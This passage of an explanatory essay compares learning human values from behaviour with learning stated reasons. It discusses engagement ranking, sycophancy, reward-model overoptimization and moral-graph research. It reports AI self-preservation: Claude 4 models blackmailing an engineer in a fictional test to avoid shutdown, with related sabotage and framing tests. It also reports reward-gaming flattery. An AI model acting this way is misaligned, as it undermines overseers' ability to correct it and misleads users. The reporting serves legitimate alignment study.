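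Rejecting an account does not prove it wrong, either. Martin would probably dislike reading that he gives to the food bank for his reputation, even if it were true. Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead him.

### Altering a motive inside the model

If a model predicts what people do by representing their motives, then changing the representation should change the prediction. Wu and Shi tested this on Gemma. They averaged the difference between the model's internal numbers for stories with one motive and for stories with the opposite motive, then added some of this difference to the numbers just before the model rated Dr. Bauer. Shifting the numbers toward an unflattering motive raised the ratings of self-interest and hostility to the human level. The rating of duty fell only when the shift was so large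 that the other ratings had gone past the human level.

This shows more than a probe can, because the change affected the answer, while a probe may detect information that the model never uses. But a system that represents only in general terms that someone is behaving badly could produce the same result. This is a real possibility, since one shift raised both unflattering ratings.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses separating cases to study how 14 open models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The parts of a model that affect these completions might handle moral questions in particular, any judgment of conduct, or just the word "morally". To tell these apart, the researchers wrote 282 pairs of phrases. Some concern morality, some other standards such as etiquette or prudence, and some don't judge anyone's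 conduct. Each appears both with and without the word "morally". If a part of the model matters only when that word is present, it probably has more to do with the word than with morality.

A similar test of motives could use the donors. If researchers strengthened a model's representation of Martin's wish for recognition, the model should assign a higher probability to his giving when the food bank prints names, but not when gifts are anonymous. Its predictions about Ruth should stay the same. Strengthening a representation of general bad character would not produce this pattern.

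Even a perfect result would only show how the model arrives at its predictions. As Wang points out, a model can faithfully follow its own account of a person even when that account is wrong. It might predict everything Martin does by assuming he is vain, when in fact he is lonely and likes it when people at church mention his gift.

### Choosing for someone

The last test is to let a model make a choice for a person and then ask her what she thinks of it. For instance, Ruth could let an assistant donate her \$50 this December. If the food bank already has all the money it can use, an assistant that copies her habits will send the money there anyway, while one that understands her reasons will find another charity that feeds people. When Ruth hears what each would have done, she will probably prefer the second choice, even though it is not what her record predicts.

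This is also an illustration. Yun and colleagues ran a milder version in which the system answered questions in participants' place and the participants judged the answers, but the answers had no practical consequences for anyone.

Ruth's approval of a choice would be better evidence that the assistant can act on her behalf than a correct prediction. However, a system that knew nothing about her could earn her approval by choosing a charity that nearly everyone likes, or by describing its choice persuasively. And if people defend photographs they didn't choose, Ruth may find good reasons for almost any gift. Researchers could measure these effects by sometimes showing her a choice that the assistant had made for a different donor. If she approved of 85% of the choices made for her and 75% of the others, only the 10-percentage-point difference would be evidence that the assistant knew something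 about her. They should also ask her again a month later, when she may have changed her mind.

Martin is a harder case. An assistant that understood that he gives for recognition would look for a charity that prints its donors' names prominently. He might be delighted, or ashamed that the assistant had noticed his motive.

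## What happens when a system acts on values learned from behavior, and do recorded reasons help?

Ruth and Martin are invented, but social media companies already choose what real people see by predicting what they will do. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, share the post or linger on it for two minutes. Ranking posts this way treats engagement as a revealed preference, a sign that the user wants to see the post.

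### Clicks and what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The recent posts were a fair comparison because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. The users then rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar posts on Twitter.

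The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and they left users feeling worse about that side. Users reported more anger, sadness and anxiety after reading them, but also slightly more happiness.

Users said they wanted the algorithm's posts, which were chosen by predicted engagement, only slightly more than recent posts overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political posts less than recent political ones (by 0.18). If ratings followed a bell curve, a user would prefer a random post from the algorithm to a random recent one about 52% of the time, and about 45% of the time if both were political. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed.

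People may say they don't want angry posts partly because that answer sounds better. Ranking by their answers also had the drawback of dropping posts from the other political side. When the researchers ranked each user's roughly twenty posts by how much the user wanted them, the top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely for this reason. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had few posts to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so a real platform might do better. They also measured only immediate reactions. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarization.

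A newer study suggests that some kinds of engagement reflect people's values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to them. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then compared each user's ranking of the values with the values in different sets of posts, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30 on average.

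| Posts compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users shared | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they object to it, and "Well put" and "you should be ashamed" both count as replies. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could add up to 27 times as much to a post's score as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and so receive more of them. This is plausible but unproven, because replies made up only about 7% of the engagement they recorded and they ran no experiment to test the cause.

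### Flattery

A chatbot trained on raters' choices can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one begins by calling the user's question brilliant, and raters value this compliment at half a point. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they will pick that answer about 62% of the time. A reward model that has learned this predicts raters correctly and does no harm as long as it is used only for prediction. But when developers train a chatbot to get high scores from it, the compliment always raises the score, so the chatbot learns to compliment almost every user, even though raters pick the complimentary answer only about 62% of the time.

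Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a satisfied user may have been well served or subtly manipulated, and that we can't tell which from satisfaction alone.

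In the example of the compliment, the reward model was right about what raters would pick. Real reward models also make mistakes, and the harder developers optimize for a high score, the more of that score comes from the mistakes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the improvement in true quality followed

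$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the improvement peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5, and has vanished by the time $d$ is 10. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, did better. A reward model can therefore be accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor guide to extraordinary ones, which are the ones that optimization produces.

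### Knowing people's weaknesses but not their values

Some researchers hope to infer what people want by first learning their biases. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn against this in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. A system that has learned only a person's weaknesses can achieve its objective only by exploiting them, while one that has learned only his values has to offer him something he values.

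They illustrated this with a simulated website that picks one video a day for each user from a thousand. The program's goal is to get the user to watch the whole video. Five numbers describe how well a video fits the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five describe how well its tricks, such as cliff-hangers, fit his weaknesses. The user finishes the video with probability

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

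where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and his preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and his weaknesses. Watching the video is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to him, compared with zero for doing something else.

Suppose one video suits him well but has few tricks ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.5$). He has a 58% chance of finishing it, and it is worth 5 to him. Another suits him badly but ends every scene on a cliff-hanger ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.2$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.05$). He has a 78% chance of finishing that one, so the program picks it, even though it is worth −10 to him.

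In the simulation, users finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a program that had complete information about them, but ended up worse off by about 2.4 points a day. When a program chose the video each user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% but ended up about 3 points better off. A program that started with information only about users' weaknesses did them the most harm at first, and less as it learned their preferences. One that started with information only about their preferences did the least harm, but became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses.

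Gorman and Armstrong built much of this result into the model by assuming that the tricks were worth nothing to users and choosing how much a bad video harmed them. In a finding they emphasize less, the program that knew everything, including their exact preferences, still harmed users because its goal was to get videos finished. So a system that learns people's values can still harm them if it has a different goal.

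Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn values directly instead of working them out from behavior and biases. But Armstrong had already helped prove that behavior cannot reveal values without further assumptions, and he and Gorman admit that nobody could list all of those assumptions by hand.

### A statistician's objection

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) raises objections to training on observed behavior that are familiar to survey researchers. The people who supply the data may differ from the people the system will serve, and those who decline to take part may differ from those who agree. People tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says and to favor the first or last option on a list. A choice between two answers is also a crude measure of what someone cares about.

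More data does not remove any of these errors. Suppose raters choose between two equally good answers and pick the first one 55% of the time. Collecting ten million comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of that 55%. Developers could cancel out this bias by randomizing the order of the answers, but only if they already suspected it.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend training AI on principles that people have stated in advance. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rational principles and rather bad at following them. The smoker is an example. They accept using observed behavior to correct a system after its release. But somebody has to choose the principles, and a small committee is even less representative than a pool of raters. Choosing a principle also does not settle how to apply it, as Razeghi argued.

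### Thick models of value

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a machine that learned only their preferences, even perfectly, would miss the values and reasons behind them. The paper also questions whether one number can represent everything a person cares about. For example, a woman may be unable to choose between a job abroad and staying near her elderly mother, even if the job paid another \$100 a year. If the two were worth exactly the same to her, the extra money would settle the matter. She may have no common scale on which to compare them, but a reward function would still have to score them on one.

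The paper suggests letting models leave some options unranked. It also proposes that everyone affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, and that the system follow those standards instead of any one person's preferences. For example, a tutoring program should meet the standards of good teaching even when a pupil would rather just have the answers.

*Full-Stack Alignment*, which shares two of its authors, calls for "thick models of value". These would record what a person values along with why it matters and how it relates to other values, and would exclude things that are not values at all, such as cravings and passing fads. Here is how three kinds of record might describe Ruth, the donor who gives out of duty:

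| Kind of record | What it might contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ordering | She would rather give \$50 to the food bank than keep it | Whether she gives from duty, habit or vanity |
| Free text | "I believe in generosity" | What generosity requires when the food bank has all it can use |
| Thick model | When she gives, she looks for people who are going without food, and she sees doing so as part of living well | Whether this is true of her |

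Edelman and colleagues object that preference orderings mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts his career before his family looks the same in the data whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to correct preferences by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by asking what a fully informed person would choose. But the preferences themselves don't determine which conditions to leave out or what counts as full information. Sen made a similar point about the dinner guest.

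Free text is more flexible but also vaguer. If developers tell a chatbot to "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the chatbot could supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions, and all three are helpful in some sense. When asked for their values, people also often give slogans, such as "Abolish the Police", which may express a considered view or only loyalty to a side.

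A thick model would limit what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence without determining what anyone says. One possible rule is that a value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would rule out getting rich but allow friendship. Another is that a new value counts as an improvement only if it corrects a mistake or omission in an old one. For example, a person torn between honesty and tact might realize that what matters to her is respect, and use that to decide when to be blunt.

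Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "still mostly theoretical" and that few implementations exist. It also requires normative assumptions. Someone has to decide, for example, that wealth is only a means, and a man who grew up hungry might disagree. But these assumptions would at least be written down where people could dispute them, whereas a reward model's assumptions are hidden in the choice of data.

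### The moral graph

The best-developed thick model comes from an experiment by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and that is not merely a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what she cares about.

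Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, who were representative in age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot:

- A Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, since he won't do his homework.
- Someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarized the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card about the abortion question described looking for more experienced people in the girl's life who could help her get perspective. 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with "Abortion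 is murder".

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

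The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. If every value starts with one point and passes on 85% of its score, B has 1 point, A has 1.85 and D has 2.57. D gets some credit for being wiser than B even though nobody compared the two, which wouldn't happen in a simple vote.

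About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. On the abortion question, the most common value among women who had considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that their method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The result is encouraging, but it concerns a single value, which came up in about 13 conversations.

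People's approval of their cards is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote the cards and people can defend choices they did not make, as Johansson's participants did with photographs. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could have measured this by also showing some participants a story with the change reversed. If people had approved of both directions, the arrows would be little evidence of which values they consider wiser.

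The researchers did not test whether the cards predicted what people did, or whether people would endorse a choice that an assistant made using their cards. They also did not train a model on the graph. They argue that the graph should reduce over-optimization because each value applies only in certain contexts, but they offer no data on this. Part of the complaint against free text also applies to the cards, because they are written in ordinary language that a language model has to interpret.

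### Teaching a model the reasons

The evidence that reasons help is better when developers want to give a model values of its own. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to prevent this. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

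| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

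In the first two sets of examples, the AI always did the right thing, and the second set also gave the AI's reasons. The last set was the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. It worked as well as text that resembled the tests and was 28 times as long, and it produced the best behavior on a broader set of checks.

The researchers also tried selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for human feedback. This worked even less well than having a language model check that the AI had behaved properly. They think the reward model evaluated this kind of situation poorly.

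Much of the advice set's success came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehavior was 19%. But rewriting may improve an answer in many ways besides its reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons caused all of the improvement. The tests also cover only some of the ways a model can misbehave.

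*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of reasons. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a love of America. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Like Ruth and Martin's identical records, these conversations were consistent with either reason. Afterwards, the first copy favored cheaper things in art, fashion and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

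In another experiment, the team compared a short set of rules with two longer versions, one with explanations of the rules and one with more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misbehavior, but the explanations were better at stopping models from misusing their own rules to justify doing harm. In one model, the rate of such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more rules. However, a model given enough examples that included step-by-step reasoning could do about as well without first reading the documents.

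All of these experiments are about instilling values in a model, not learning what people value. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. Kutasov and colleagues knew which reasons they wanted to teach and could write as many examples as they liked. Someone who wants to learn Ruth's values has to find out her reasons, and a wrong explanation of them could be just as effective in training as a correct one. The Llama models learned whichever of the two explanations they were given, and neither was more correct than the other.

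### Could better data about preferences do the same work?

Someone who favors the preference-based approach can reply that the cheese experiment only shows that the data were too narrow. Thrift and patriotism would lead to different choices between an expensive American cheddar and a cheap French Brie. A few dozen choices like that, from cheese to cars, would distinguish the two without anyone writing down a reason. Anything a thick model records about a choice could also go into the description of the options, as when economists describe a slice of cake as the second largest.

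Better models of choice might also correct much of what went wrong on Twitter. In the preprint of their study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe a recommender system that considers when users return to a site, on the theory that people return to what they value and not just to what grabs their attention. Another method uses passive behavior, such as lingering on a post, only to the extent that it agrees with what users say they want. Some platforms already combine short surveys with engagement data, and a group of 18 experts agreed that this can improve user retention. Epstein's results also support this view, because a feed that learned mainly from likes and shares would probably fit people's values much better than one that learned from replies.

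This reply is strong on prediction. Guessing at people's states of mind improved HumanLM's predictions, but more data about their choices might improve them more. The reply is weaker on which choices should count. A system that treats return visits as evidence of value would infer that the smoker values cigarettes, unless its designers judged that addiction distorts his choices. Thick models are meant to make this kind of assumption explicit.

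There are also far too many possible choices to ask about them all. Edelman and colleagues point out that anyone who studies preferences has to pick a few comparisons to offer, and needs some idea of what people might value to pick them well. Offering the expensive cheddar is a useful test only if the researcher has already thought of both thrift and patriotism. A person's own explanation can suggest the right question immediately, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

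Researchers could compare the two approaches on the same people. One assistant might learn from 200 of a person's choices, and the other from 100 choices and a half-hour interview about her reasons. Both would then make decisions for her in unfamiliar situations, and she would judge the results a month later without knowing which assistant had made each decision.
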